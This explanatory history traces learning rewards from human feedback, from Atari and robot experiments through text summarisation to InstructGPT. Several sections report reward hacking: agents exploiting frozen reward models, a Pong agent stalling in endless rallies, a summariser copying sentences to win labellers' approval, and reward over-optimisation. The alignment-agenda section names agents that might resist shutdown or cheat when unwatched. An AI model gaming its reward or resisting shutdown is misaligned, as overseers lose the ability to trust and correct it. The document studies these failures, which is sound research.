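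In the racing game Enduro, by contrast, agents trained on human preferences between clips beat agents that the same algorithm trained on the true score. An agent that drives at random hardly ever passes another car, so the score gives it little to learn from, but people preferred clips in which the agent made any progress towards passing. A different algorithm, DQN, did about as well from the score alone. The human reward therefore made up for a weakness of the first algorithm, much as the thirst penalty made up for the agents' short lives in the optimal reward experiments.

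These benchmarks only test the method, since a game with a score doesn't need a reward model. To demonstrate its intended use, the researchers taught behaviours for which no reward existed. Hopper, a simulated robot with one leg, learned to do repeated backflips, landing upright each time, from 900 comparisons that took less than an hour. Another robot learned to run on one leg from 800 comparisons, and the Enduro agent learned to stay level with the other cars from about 1,300. The researchers made these comparisons themselves, and the evidence is video because there was no score to report. Anyone can recognise a backflip on video, but a formula for one would have to describe the movement of every joint.

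### Pong rallies that never ended

Christiano and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time. When they collected all the comparisons at the start, the agent in Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots.

The reward model was trained only on clips of a beginner's play and captured only part of the true reward. As the agent improved, it reached situations that the early clips didn't include. The corridor agent that stayed in cell 2 failed for the same reason. The full method corrects such errors because people keep reviewing clips of the agent's current behavior.

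The researchers also tested different forms of question. The robots learned much less well when a program gave each clip's exact total reward instead of comparing two clips, probably because totals vary so widely that a network has trouble predicting them. In the Atari games, where the researchers reduced rewards to little more than their sign, neither form was consistently better. Learning from single frames required many more comparisons than learning from clips. Longer clips gave more information per answer but less per frame. Because people needed a moment to understand any clip, the researchers chose the shortest length that made this time worthwhile.

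### Adding demonstrations

Comparisons teach little if every clip shows an agent getting nowhere, and in some games an untrained agent gets nowhere for a very long time. They are also a slow way to communicate. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, counted 750 comparisons as an hour's work, and each one conveys roughly one bit of information. They therefore let an expert player go first:

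1. The expert records a few episodes of a game.
2. The agent learns to imitate them.
3. Annotators compare clips of the imitating agent, and the reward model learns from their answers.
4. The agent trains for 100,000 steps on the predicted reward, annotators compare some of the new clips, and the reward model learns again. This step repeats 500 times.

In some runs, a program added comparisons that always ranked a clip of the expert above a clip of the early agent. The researchers did not use an ensemble, because choosing comparisons by disagreement among its models had worked no better than choosing them at random.

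The experiments used nine games, including three in which points are very hard to find (Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye). In most runs a program compared the clips in place of a person, making up to 6,800 comparisons per game. About 1,000 comparisons were enough to beat pure imitation in seven of the nine games. The clear exception was Private Eye, where comparisons made agents perform much worse unless the program also added the expert's clips. Without demonstrations, agents made no progress in Private Eye or Montezuma's Revenge. Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance.

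The table gives average scores for six of the games. Both agents learned from the same demonstrations, and the agent with the learned reward also had the extra comparisons.

| Game | Expert | Agent with learned reward | Agent with true score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 11 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | 3,000 | 4,640 |
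| Hero | 71,023 | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 500 | 12,400 |

The agents surpassed the expert in Pong and Enduro, which pure imitation could not have achieved, although the expert lost at Pong by eight points and so was not hard to beat. In Seaquest, the agents never learned to surface, and the game shows a weakness of comparisons. Bringing divers to the surface earns far more than shooting enemies, but a person or program that prefers 100 points to 10 gives the same answer as one that prefers 11 to 10. The reward model can learn how much more the divers are worth only if its training comparisons happen to include rewards in between.

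Real annotators did worse than the program in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. They mislabelled 5 to 10% of the pairs, which did little harm in most games but a lot in Montezuma's Revenge. They also judged play by more than the score. In Montezuma's Revenge they punished deaths, which cost no points in the game, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent could sometimes get more reward by missing the ball and then making an easy hit when play restarted. The same habit of rewarding steps toward a goal had helped in Enduro, but annotators can't know in advance whether such shaping will help or hurt.

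### Exploiting a frozen reward model

Ibarz and colleagues then took the reward model from the best run in each game, stopped updating it, and trained a new agent on it from scratch. Although the new agent had a finished reward model from the first step, it did not do significantly better in any game than an agent that had learned alongside its reward model. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where its predicted reward kept rising while its game score collapsed.

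Each of these reward models had already guided one agent to success, but it had learned from situations that agent visited. A new agent takes a different path and finds errors that nobody has corrected. Ibarz and colleagues trace some of the loopholes to timing. The learned reward followed the score well over 1,000 steps but less closely over 25. If the reward comes just before the agent picks up a treasure, for example, the agent may get more reward by repeatedly approaching the treasure and backing away than by taking it.

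When the reward model and the agent learn together, annotators soon see clips of such a trick and can rate them poorly. Scores also sometimes dropped temporarily during joint training, but the researchers found lasting exploitation only when they froze the reward model. Later work measured how far true quality falls as training against a fixed reward model continues.

This is good evidence that continued feedback works in Atari games, where anyone can see that an agent is running back and forth pointlessly, but weaker evidence that it works in tasks where a trick looks like success.

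### A research programme for alignment

Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, proposed a much broader use for reward models. They wanted to address the *agent alignment problem*, which is how to build agents that behave as their users intend. In their proposal, a reward model learns *what* to achieve from the user's feedback, and the agent learns *how* to achieve it through reinforcement learning.

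Separating the reward model from the agent lets developers test the reward model on its own and replace the agent with a better one without collecting all the feedback again. The user judges results and, unlike a TAMER trainer, does not have to work out which of many actions produced them.

The proposal is also meant to address many safety problems together. An agent might resist being switched off, cause damage on the way to its goal, or cheat when nobody is watching. Users dislike all of these behaviours, so a correct reward model would penalise them without a separate solution for each. Leike and colleagues prove that a suitable reward exists by defining one that the agent receives only while its history belongs to the set of all acceptable histories. The proof establishes little because it takes that set as given. They note that it remains to be seen whether a model can learn such a reward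 from a practical amount of data.

The programme rests on two assumptions:

- *Models can learn users' intentions accurately enough.* Most people manage to learn what others want, and machine learning has done well with concepts that nobody can define exactly, such as the visual difference between cats and dogs.
- *For many tasks, judging a result is easier than producing it.* The backflip is an example. Leike and colleagues also compare this to problems in computer science such as finding a round trip that visits every point of a network exactly once. Finding one can take extremely long, but checking a proposed trip is quick.

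"Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling" (2018) assumes that, for many tasks, judging outcomes is easier than producing the right behavior. It notes that yes-or-no questions can be an exception, because the user may have to answer the question herself to tell whether "yes" is right. In that case, the paper argues, the user can ask for an explanation, which is usually easier to check than to produce. That seems right for a mathematical proof, but less so for an explanation whose flaws only an expert would notice.

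Leike and colleagues propose *recursive reward modelling* for results that are too long or too technical for an unaided person to judge. Agents trained on simpler tasks help the user judge the next agent. For example, if an agent is learning to write fantasy novels, reading a whole novel for every comparison would take the user far too long, so one helper summarises the plot, another checks the grammar, and another follows how the characters develop. The user trains the helpers with reward models of their own, then uses their reports to judge the novel. This can work only if helping to judge is simpler than the task being judged. The helpers must also cover everything that matters, since the writing agent may do anything with an aspect that no helper checks. Leike and colleagues leave open whether the helpers' mistakes would grow or shrink from one level to the next.

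They list five obstacles:

- The method may need more feedback than anyone can afford.
- The reward model may be wrong about situations that the agent has not yet visited.
- The agent may exploit errors in the reward model or interfere with the process that computes the reward.
- Some results are so bad that they must not happen even once.
- The agent may fail to do what a correct reward asks of it.

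They call the agent's exploitation of errors in the reward model possibly the greatest weakness of the approach, and reprint the frozen-model results to illustrate it. Continued feedback, the remedy from the Atari experiments, corrects a mistake only after the agent has made it, so an assistant could learn not to send a certain kind of email only after sending one. They suggest collecting feedback on imagined situations and using agents that plan with a world model, so that the reward model can reject an action before the agent takes it.

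Leike and colleagues set aside the questions of whose preferences an agent should follow, how to combine different people's preferences, and when an agent should disobey. They consider one agent with one user, and claim that their method suits any answer to these questions as long as there is enough feedback. But even a robot experiment can raise the question of how to combine people's preferences. In the 2017 experiments, several contractors sometimes gave feedback to the same agent, and Christiano and colleagues suspected that disagreement between them was one reason human answers were less useful than the program's. Those contractors had a shared written instruction to follow, which users of a general assistant do not.

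The programme is a list of questions to investigate about whether reward modelling can achieve alignment. Leike and colleagues say plainly that it is not a plan that would achieve alignment if someone carried it out.

### Do people add up rewards?

All these experiments assume that people tend to prefer the clip with the larger total reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues dispute this in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022). The group included Peter Stone, who had designed TAMER with Knox. They compare two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In the first, the car heads straight for the wall, but the clip ends before the crash. In the second, the car escapes a crash with a scrape. The scrape reduces the reward, while the crash happens too late to count. The first clip therefore has the higher total, though most people would surely prefer the second.

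Knox and colleagues propose that people judge by *regret*, the amount by which a clip falls short of the best possible behaviour. If actions have certain results,

regret = V\*(start) − [ total reward in the clip + V\*(end) ]

where V\* is the return that the best policy would earn from a state onwards. The probability of preferring clip 1 is then 1 / [1 + exp(regret₁ − regret₂)], the Bradley-Terry formula with regret in place of reward and the sign reversed.

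Suppose each step in the five-cell corridor gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches the exit, with no discounting. In one clip the agent walks from cell 1 to cell 3, and in another it walks from cell 3 back to cell 1. Both clips have a total reward of −2, so the standard model predicts that people will choose between them at random. The best return is −4 from cell 1 and −2 from cell 3, so the forward walk has a regret of −4 − (−2 − 2) = 0 and the backward walk has a regret of −2 − (−2 − 4) = 4. The regret model therefore predicts that people will choose the forward walk 98% of the time.

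When luck plays a part, they define regret by the quality of the decisions rather than the results. A clip of someone buying a winning lottery ticket has a high total reward, but buying the ticket was still a bad decision.

Knox and colleagues also object on theoretical grounds that the standard model cannot always recover the task. Adding 2 to the reward of every step in the corridor changes each step's reward from -1 to 1. The totals of two equally long clips rise by the same amount, so every predicted probability stays the same, but the best policy is now to stay in the corridor forever. The agents of 2017 avoided this problem because their episodes had no visible end, and Knox and colleagues suspect that the problem partly explains why other researchers also fix the length of their tasks. Regret does change when the best policy changes. They prove that unlimited comparisons made by regret,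 covering every pair of clips, are enough to find a reward with the same best policies as the true one.

The proof concerns judges who follow the regret formula, so the researchers tested whether people do. They recruited participants online and taught them to steer a delivery van around a 10-by-10 grid. Reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep cost $50, and each stretch of road cost $1 or $2. Coins and roadblocks changed the total slightly. After removing people who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 answers from 50 participants.

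On answers held back for testing, the average loss was 0.69 for pure guessing, 0.62 for the total-reward model and 0.57 for the regret model. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of about 50%, 54% and 57% for the answers people gave, so the regret model predicted people better, but neither model predicted them well. When there were few comparisons to learn from, rewards learned with the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often. With larger shares of the data, both models always led to near-optimal driving. However, the researchers had collected part of the data specifically to help the standard total-reward model. Without that part, it did worse than moving at random.

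Regret also takes a lot of computation, because it depends on the best policy for the reward that the model is still learning. An exact method would have to solve the task again after every adjustment to the reward, as in early inverse reinforcement learning. Knox and colleagues used an approximation based on a set of policies prepared in advance. Their learned reward had six features, whereas the Atari reward models worked from pixels. The formula also assumes that people can recognise the best behaviour, which is doubtful for a difficult task.

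One reply is that how people judge depends on what they were asked to do. The 2017 instructions told contractors to pick the clip "in which better things happen", to consider only events they could see in it, and to ignore how the agent had got into its situation. These instructions push people towards judging a clip by its total reward. Knox and colleagues agree that instructions can influence people, and suggest using instructions to encourage judgement by regret.

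Another reply is that the mistake may do little harm. A clip's regret is the negative of the sum of its steps' advantages under the best policy. If people judge by regret and a developer fits the standard model to their answers, the model learns this advantage as its "reward". In the corridor, the advantage is 0 for a step forward and −2 for a step back, and an agent that maximises it walks straight to the exit. Knox and several co-authors examined this case in 2023, in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, and found that the learned reward is strongly shaped and does little harm if developers avoid one pitfall. Comparisons of equally long clips still cannot determine whether a constant has been added to the reward for every step, and in the corridor a constant above 1 would make pacing back and forth for ever worthwhile. Such a reward model may also send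 an agent the wrong way once the layout changes, as in the maze with the moved gap.

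## The move to text, 2015 to 2020

A program that writes text can be treated as a reinforcement learning agent, as in Wulfmeier's work on demonstrations. Each action adds a word or part of a word (a *token*), and the state is the prompt, such as an article to summarise, plus the text so far. Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues set up the problem this way in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015) and gave the agent a single reward at the end of each text.

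In this setting, the result of each action is certain, so the agent can practise without a learned world model. Researchers often drop discounting too (γ = 1), so the return of a text is its final score, and the function that assigns this score defines almost the whole task.

Comparisons are also easier to interpret with text. Two summaries of one article begin from the same prompt, whereas the clips from Atari games usually began in different situations. The best possible return from that prompt is the same for both summaries, and nothing follows either one, so the regret formula and the total-reward formula predict the same choice. Adding a constant to every score doesn't change which policy is best, because it raises every policy's return equally.

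The main difficulty is the number of possible texts. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁴⁰ sequences of ten words, so an agent that picks words at random will almost never write anything worth rewarding.

### Automatic metrics as rewards

Developers usually train a language model to predict the next word of texts that people have written. Ranzato and colleagues pointed out that a model trained only this way continues a person's words during training but must continue its own afterwards, so one mistake can put it in an unfamiliar situation and lead to more. They also noted that researchers judged the model's output by measures it had not been trained to improve.

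The most common measures were BLEU for translations and ROUGE for summaries, which compare the machine's text with a reference written by a person. BLEU measures how many of the machine's short word sequences also occur in the reference, and penalises texts that are too short. ROUGE-2 is the share of the reference's pairs of neighbouring words that also occur in the machine's text. If the reference is "the cat sat on the mat", the jumbled "on the mat the cat sat" scores 80% because it contains four of the five pairs, while the sensible "a feline rested on the rug" contains only one and scores 20%.

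To train on such a score, Ranzato and colleagues used REINFORCE, an algorithm from 1992:

change in the model's parameters ∝ (r − r̄) × ∇ log p(text)

Here r is the score of a text the model wrote, r̄ is the expected score, and p(text) is the model's probability of writing that text. The rule has the same form as COACH's, except that a score above or below r̄ replaces praise or criticism.

REINFORCE never produced a usable model from a random start. The researchers therefore introduced it gradually, in a method they called MIXER:

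1. The model learns to predict the next word of human texts. After this, it hesitates between roughly 50 words at each step instead of 10,000.
2. It continues to imitate most of each text but chooses the last two or three words itself, with the metric as reward.
3. It takes over a few more words at a time until it writes the whole text.

Compared with imitation alone, MIXER raised ROUGE-2 from 13.0 to 16.2 for news headlines and BLEU from 17.7 to 20.7 for translations. But the gains were specific to the metric used as the reward. Training on ROUGE lowered the headlines' BLEU score from 8.2 to 5.8, and the two scores alone don't show whether the headlines got better or worse.

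According to *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016), reinforcement learning raised the BLEU score of Google's English-to-French translator by 0.81 points but barely changed how human raters judged the translations. Google's researchers suggested three possible explanations, which their test could not distinguish: their sample of 500 translations was too small, the gain was too slight for people to notice, or BLEU did not match what people value.

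Romain Paulus, Caiming Xiong and Richard Socher got a much clearer result in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization* (2017). They trained one summariser by imitation, one with ROUGE as its reward, and one with a mixture of the two objectives. Five people rated each summary of 100 news articles without knowing where it came from. *A Survey on Neural Abstractive Summarization Methods and Factual Consistency of Summarization* (2022) lists the average ratings:

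| Training | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE as reward | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Mixture | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The summariser trained only on ROUGE had the highest scores on two versions of the metric but the least readable summaries, which often ended in short, broken-off sentences. Combining the ROUGE objective with imitation fixed this. *Answers Unite! Unsupervised Metrics for Reinforced Summarization Models* (2019) gives the weights as 0.9984 for the ROUGE objective and 0.0016 for imitation. Imitation could still matter at such a small weight because the ROUGE objective multiplies its terms by the difference between two ROUGE scores, which is usually small.

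### Rewards learned from readers

Human ratings could replace these metrics, but they can be too noisy to learn from. An earlier project had users of an online shop rate about 70,000 translated product titles on a five-star scale, but training on the resulting 148,000 ratings failed. *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (2020) cites this as a case where noise may have completely prevented learning.

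Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler therefore collected far fewer ratings under better conditions for *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (2018). They took 800 English translations of sentences from German TED talks. Sixteen students who knew both languages rated the translations from 1 to 5, and 14 others compared them in pairs.

Comparisons did not prove more reliable than ratings. Agreement within each group was low, at 0.23 for ratings and 0.24 for comparisons on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Correcting for strict and generous raters raised the ratings score to 0.28. Comparisons have no such correction. Individuals were more consistent with themselves when comparing, but the groups were too small to establish a difference.

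Kreutzer and colleagues then trained a reward model on each kind of judgement and used it to improve a translation system. The system's BLEU score rose from 27.0 to 28.1 with the ratings and to 27.8 with the comparisons. Training directly on the 800 ratings gave only 27.5, because without a reward model to score new translations, the system could learn only from those that somebody had rated.

This result is weak evidence of what readers want, because the researchers judged the final translations only by automatic metrics. They had also trained their reward models on 90,000 other translations scored by BLEU, so some of the gain may have come from that data.

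Böhm, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries*, asked readers about the final texts. They first examined why ROUGE, a popular metric, makes a poor reward. ROUGE can rank summarisation systems reliably when its scores are averaged over many articles, but reinforcement learning needs a score for each summary. Across 2,500 summaries of 500 news articles, with each summary rated by five people, the correlation between ROUGE and the human ratings was below 0.3. More than half of the summaries that were good according to ROUGE were not good according to the human ratings.

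Their reward model takes the article and the summary as input, without a reference text. BERT, an existing language model, converts both into lists of numbers, and a small network turns these into a score. They tried fitting the ratings directly and fitting the preferences the ratings implied, using the Bradley-Terry formula. Fitting preferences worked slightly better and gave a correlation of about 0.5.

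The cleaner of the two tests changed the reward of an existing summariser from ROUGE to the learned model. The summariser's ROUGE-1 score fell from 40.9 to 39.2, but its average human rating rose from 1.75 to 2.20 on a scale from 1 to 3. Readers rated the new version higher for 75% of the articles and the old one higher for 15%. The test covered only 20 articles and three readers, but the difference was statistically significant. Both versions could still get facts wrong, because the reward trained only the part that selected sentences, not the part that rephrased them. For example, one summary attributed to the boxer Floyd Mayweather a promise made by his opponent, Manny Pacquiao.

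### The KL penalty

A learned reward can be badly wrong about texts unlike those that people have judged. Kreutzer and colleagues made the translation system favour its most probable outputs during training, to keep them close to the kind of text the reward model had been trained on. The method that became standard in the later OpenAI work came from research on music generation.

In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) trained a network on 30,000 songs to predict the next note. Its melodies lacked direction and often repeated a single note, so the researchers added rewards for following rules of music theory. Because they knew these rules were an incomplete description of good music, they kept a fixed copy of the original network and penalised the retrained network for moving away from it. The idea comes from *KL control*, a branch of control theory in which an agent maximises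 reward but is penalised for departing from a default policy.

For text, the reward with this charge is

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[ π(y | x) / ρ(y | x) ]

where

- x is the prompt and y the finished text,
- r is the score from the reward model,
- π(y | x) is the probability that the policy in training writes y,
- ρ(y | x) is the probability that the fixed *reference model* writes y, and
- β sets the size of the charge.

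The average of the logarithm over the policy's own texts is the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*, or KL, between the policy and the reference model. It is 0 if the two are identical and grows as the policy more often produces texts that the reference model rarely produces.

Suppose only two replies to a prompt are possible. The reference model writes a sensible reply 99% of the time and a strange one 1% of the time. The reward model scores the sensible reply 1 and mistakenly scores the strange one 3. Without a penalty, the highest-scoring policy always writes the strange reply. With β = 1, that policy's penalty is log(1 / 0.01) = 4.6, which lowers its score to 3 − 4.6 = −1.6. A policy that copies the reference model has no penalty and averages 1.02.

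The best policy lies between the two, and has the form

π(y | x) ∝ ρ(y | x) × exp( r(x, y) / β )

With β = 1, the sensible reply has weight 0.99 × e¹ = 2.69 and the strange one 0.01 × e³ = 0.20, so the policy produces the strange reply 7% of the time. This share rises to 36% with β = 0.5 and to almost 100% with β = 0.1. The penalty limits the effect of a mistake in the reward but doesn't eliminate it. If the reference model made all texts equally likely and β were 1, this would be the maximum-entropy formula that Ziebart and colleagues fitted to taxi routes.

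In the music experiment, a network trained on the rules alone lost what it had learned from the songs. The original network assigned the rules-only network's notes an average probability of about 0.026, roughly the same as choosing at random among the 38 available actions. Networks trained with the penalty stayed closer to the songs and still followed most of the rules. The two best versions cut the share of notes in excessive repetitions from 63% to nearly zero. Listeners preferred melodies from all the penalised networks to those from the original.

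A KL penalty offers little protection against bad outputs to which the reference model assigns a high probability, because it measures only distance from that model. Jaques and colleagues also trained a network to write chemical formulas for molecules that might be useful as drugs. The network learned to earn a high reward with a bare "N" or a long chain of carbon atoms, and the researchers had to add special penalties for both. Even then it favoured simple molecules rich in carbon, partly because the reference model already gave carbon a high probability.

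### Four tasks and a summariser that copied

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) combined the KL penalty with a reward model trained on human choices. The policy was a version of OpenAI's language model GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. The reward model started as a copy of the same model with a new final layer that outputs a score, so it did not have to learn English from the human choices.

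Labellers saw a prompt and four outputs, and chose the best. Showing four outputs let them compare more candidates for each prompt they read. The Bradley-Terry model, extended from two options to four, gives the probability of choosing an output as its exp(score) divided by the sum of exp(score) over all four. An earlier version asked labellers to rate outputs from 1 to 10, but the ratings drifted as the policy changed and labellers got used to its new outputs.

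In two tasks, the model had to continue a passage from a book, either in a positive and happy way or with vivid physical description. After the model was trained on 5,000 comparisons per task, labellers preferred its continuations to those of the original model 88% of the time for happiness and 86% for description. Using 20,000 comparisons gave no clear improvement. For happiness, labellers also preferred the model trained on 5,000 comparisons 77% of the time over one whose reward came from a program that classified product reviews as positive or negative.

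The researchers relied on the KL penalty to keep the continuations coherent and on topic, because the labellers judged only style. In a test that used the review classifier as the reward and had no KL penalty, the model wrote strings such as "easily easily easily!" regardless of the prompt. For the happiness task, they adjusted β to keep the KL near 10. Over a 24-token continuation, a KL of 10 means that each chosen token was, on average, about 1.5 times as likely under the fine-tuned model as under the original.

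The other two tasks were to summarise posts from the discussion site Reddit and news articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*, with 60,000 comparisons each. The table shows how often labellers preferred the trained model's summaries to the alternatives:

| Alternative | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-2 model | 96% | 91% |
| Model trained to imitate human summaries | 97% | 80% |
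| Human reference summaries | 96% | 84% |
| First three sentences of the text | 45% | 40% |

The model beat human writers but lost to the opening sentences of the article, which is suspicious. Ziegler and colleagues found that on Reddit posts it copied 71% of its sentences straight from the text, and on news articles 98%. It was selective about what it copied and almost never began with a greeting such as "hi" or "hello". But the original model also skipped greetings, so this skill may not have come from the reward.

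One advantage of copying is that a sentence lifted from an article usually remains true. The researchers checked 30 of the copying model's summaries from each dataset and found that 26 were accurate for Reddit and 29 for news. The model trained on human summaries wrote in its own words, but only 8 of its Reddit summaries and 19 of its news summaries were accurate. The instructions told labellers to penalise inaccuracy and did not mention copying, so they may have pushed the model towards copying as the easiest way to be accurate.

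That doesn't explain why labellers preferred copied sentences to summaries written by people. Ziegler and colleagues suspect that many labellers checked mainly for copying, because that is a quick way to confirm that a summary is accurate. When choosing the best of four outputs, the researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time but with the labellers only about 40% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance.

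In both Ziegler's study and Böhm's, reinforcement learning produced summaries that people preferred to a competing method's, even though they scored lower on ROUGE. Böhm's group took this as a success for the learned reward, but Ziegler's group concluded that their reward model had learned what the labellers rewarded rather than what the researchers wanted. Evaluations by the same labellers could not have revealed this problem.

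### Fresh comparisons and a reversed sign

In the Atari experiments, fresh feedback on the agent's current behaviour corrected errors in the reward model. Ziegler and colleagues tested whether it would do the same for text. In *offline* training, labellers judged only outputs of the original model, and the reward model stayed fixed while the policy trained. In *online* training, labellers kept judging outputs of the current policy, and the researchers retrained the reward model 19 times.

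The two methods did equally well on the style tasks, perhaps because these required little new learning. For summaries, labellers preferred the online model 64% of the time on Reddit posts and 65% on news. These percentages are weaker evidence than they look, because training runs varied a lot and repeating them with human labellers was expensive.

Online training also made it harder to supervise the labellers. The system needed answers quickly, so the reward model might already have learned from a careless labeller's answers by the time anyone noticed the problem. The researchers partly blamed this for their failure to catch the preference for copying. As a compromise, they recommended collecting comparisons in large batches and keeping the reward model fixed between batches.

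A programming error during the project showed how much damage a good reward model can do. While reorganising their code, the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the reward, which trained the policy to produce the outputs that the reward model rated worst. This would usually produce gibberish, but the error also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, so the text stayed close to natural language. Because the instructions told labellers to treat sexually explicit text as very bad, the model soon produced only fluent, sexually explicit text, even when the prompt was innocent.

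The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only after training had finished. The labellers could see the outputs, but their low ratings pushed the model further in the wrong direction. Ziegler and colleagues suggested letting labellers stop training, much as workers in Toyota's factories can pull a cord to halt the production line.

### Better labels for summaries

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues returned to the Reddit task with larger models and worked differently with labellers. They gave labellers detailed instructions and regular feedback, and answered their questions in a shared chat room. They collected comparisons in large batches, as Ziegler's group had recommended, and kept checking whether labellers agreed with researchers. Given two summaries, labellers and researchers chose the same one 77% of the time, and researchers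 agreed with one another 73% of the time. Guessing would produce 50% agreement, so these figures can't be compared directly with those for choices out of four.

Training again used a reward model and a KL penalty, but the policy started from a model already trained to imitate human summaries. This model was also the reference for the penalty. The roughly 65,000 comparisons included summaries from people and from several versions of the policy. To limit the effect of length on the judgements, the researchers trained and tested only on posts whose human summaries had 24 to 48 tokens.

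Labellers preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback to the human references 61% of the time. For a model ten times as large, trained only by imitation, the figure was 43%. For a 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback, it was about 70%, or about 65% after correcting for its longer summaries. The references were the posters' own summaries, which are often careless, so these results do not show that the models write better summaries than a professional editor.

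The trained models also summarised news articles well, although they had received feedback only on Reddit posts. The 6.7-billion-parameter model did almost as well as a model of the same size trained on human summaries of news.

These results do not show how much of the improvement came from learning from comparisons and how much came from careful data collection. Labellers spent thousands of hours on the comparisons, and the researchers lacked the resources to collect an equal amount of high-quality human summaries for imitation. A model trained on those summaries might have closed part of the gap.

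Stiennon and colleagues also tested the reward model on its own. When they swapped the roles of the people in a human-written summary, for instance so that the wrong person did the asking, the larger reward model scored the original higher 97% of the time. Its main known flaw was a bias toward longer summaries. When labellers improved a summary by making it shorter, the model scored the edited version higher 63% of the time, while people preferred it 76% of the time. Doubling the number of training comparisons raised reward-model accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling model size raised it by about 1.8.

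### Rising scores and falling quality

An accurate reward model may still fail when a policy is heavily optimised against it. To measure this, Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of policies against an earlier version of their reward model, each with a different value of β, and asked labellers to compare the policies' summaries with human-written reference summaries. A smaller β let a policy move further from the reference model to raise its score.

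The summaries improved with light training, as the reward model predicted. As training continued, the predicted preference kept rising but labellers liked the summaries less and less, and eventually the model's scores became negatively correlated with people's preferences. This is called *over-optimisation*, where further training raises the proxy reward while true quality falls. Ibarz and colleagues had seen the same failure when they trained new Atari agents on frozen reward models. In the summarisation work, the researchers could trace the whole curve from improvement to decline, because labellers judged policies at many distances from the reference model. Later work fitted mathematical laws to such curves.

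ROUGE did worse than the reward models in a similar test that involved no further training of the policy. The researchers generated N summaries of each post and kept the one with the highest score, a method known as *best-of-N*. A larger N optimizes the score more strongly because the summary is chosen from a larger pool. Quality peaked at a smaller N with ROUGE than with the reward models, and the peak was much lower.

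ROUGE also became less useful as the summaries improved. It matched labellers' preferences on about 57% of pairs of summaries from models trained by imitation, but on only about 50%, no better than chance, of pairs from a model trained with human feedback. The reward models still matched labellers' preferences on 62% of the latter pairs.

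## Reward models in general-purpose assistants, from 2021

OpenAI's reward model for Reddit posts only had to score summaries. In 2021, Amanda Askell and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic proposed using a general assistant as a test bed for alignment research. They wanted it to be helpful, honest and harmless whatever the user asked, so a single reward model would have to score poems, computer code and career advice.

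Using reward models for general-purpose assistants required no new mathematics, because a reward model already takes the prompt as input along with the answer. If some prompts ask for exactly two paragraphs, the model can learn from people's choices that good answers to those prompts have two paragraphs. But "a good answer" is a much vaguer target than "a good summary", and the people who compared the answers had to decide most of what it meant.

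### A language model with a single output

A language model reads text from left to right and computes a list of numbers, its hidden state, at each token. Its final layer turns each hidden state into probabilities for the next token. To build a reward model, developers usually replace that layer with one that outputs a single number:

r(x, y) = w · h + b

Here x is the prompt, y the answer, h the hidden state at the last token, and w and b are learned weights. The score is computed from the last token because its hidden state is the only one that can depend on the whole answer. If h contains 4,096 numbers, the new layer has only 4,097 parameters. Nearly everything the reward model can detect in a text therefore comes from the underlying language model, which training usually adjusts as well.

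Lambert calls the version trained on pairs with the Bradley-Terry formula the most common reward model. Its loss for one comparison is

loss = −log σ( r(x, chosen answer) − r(x, rejected answer) )

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ). This is the loss from the Atari experiments without the ties and the allowance for slips. Training needs two answers at a time, but the finished model can score a single one. Developers usually go through the comparisons only once, because the model otherwise starts to memorise them.

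Both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt, so adding 5 to the score of every answer to one prompt leaves the loss unchanged. A poem with a score of 3 is therefore not necessarily better than a recipe with a score of 1.

### InstructGPT

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the method to OpenAI's GPT-3 and called the result InstructGPT. Most of the prompts came from customers who were trying out earlier versions on OpenAI's website. Nearly half asked the model to write something new, and only about 4% asked for a summary. About 40 contractors labelled the data for a process with three steps:

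1. Labellers wrote answers to some of about 13,000 prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate such demonstrations.
2. Labellers ranked several answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and the reward model learned from the rankings.
3. The imitating model practised on 31,000 prompts, with the reward model's score as its reward and a KL penalty.

In the second step, a labeller ranked between four and nine answers at once. A ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so nine answers give 36 comparisons, and each answer appears in eight of them. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass. They solved this by processing all the pairs from one prompt together, which also meant the model scored each answer only once.

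The reward model had 6 billion parameters, even when the policy had 175 billion. A smaller model saved computation, and training a reward model with 175 billion parameters could be unstable.

Labellers agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons. To test whether the reward model had only learned the tastes of particular people, the researchers split the labellers into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth. The model predicted 69.6% of the new group's choices, compared with 72.4% for the groups it was trained on. The drop was small, but OpenAI had selected these labellers partly for their agreement with its researchers. Better evidence comes from a second team of labellers, who took no screening test and preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate, though both teams came from the same recruitment firms.

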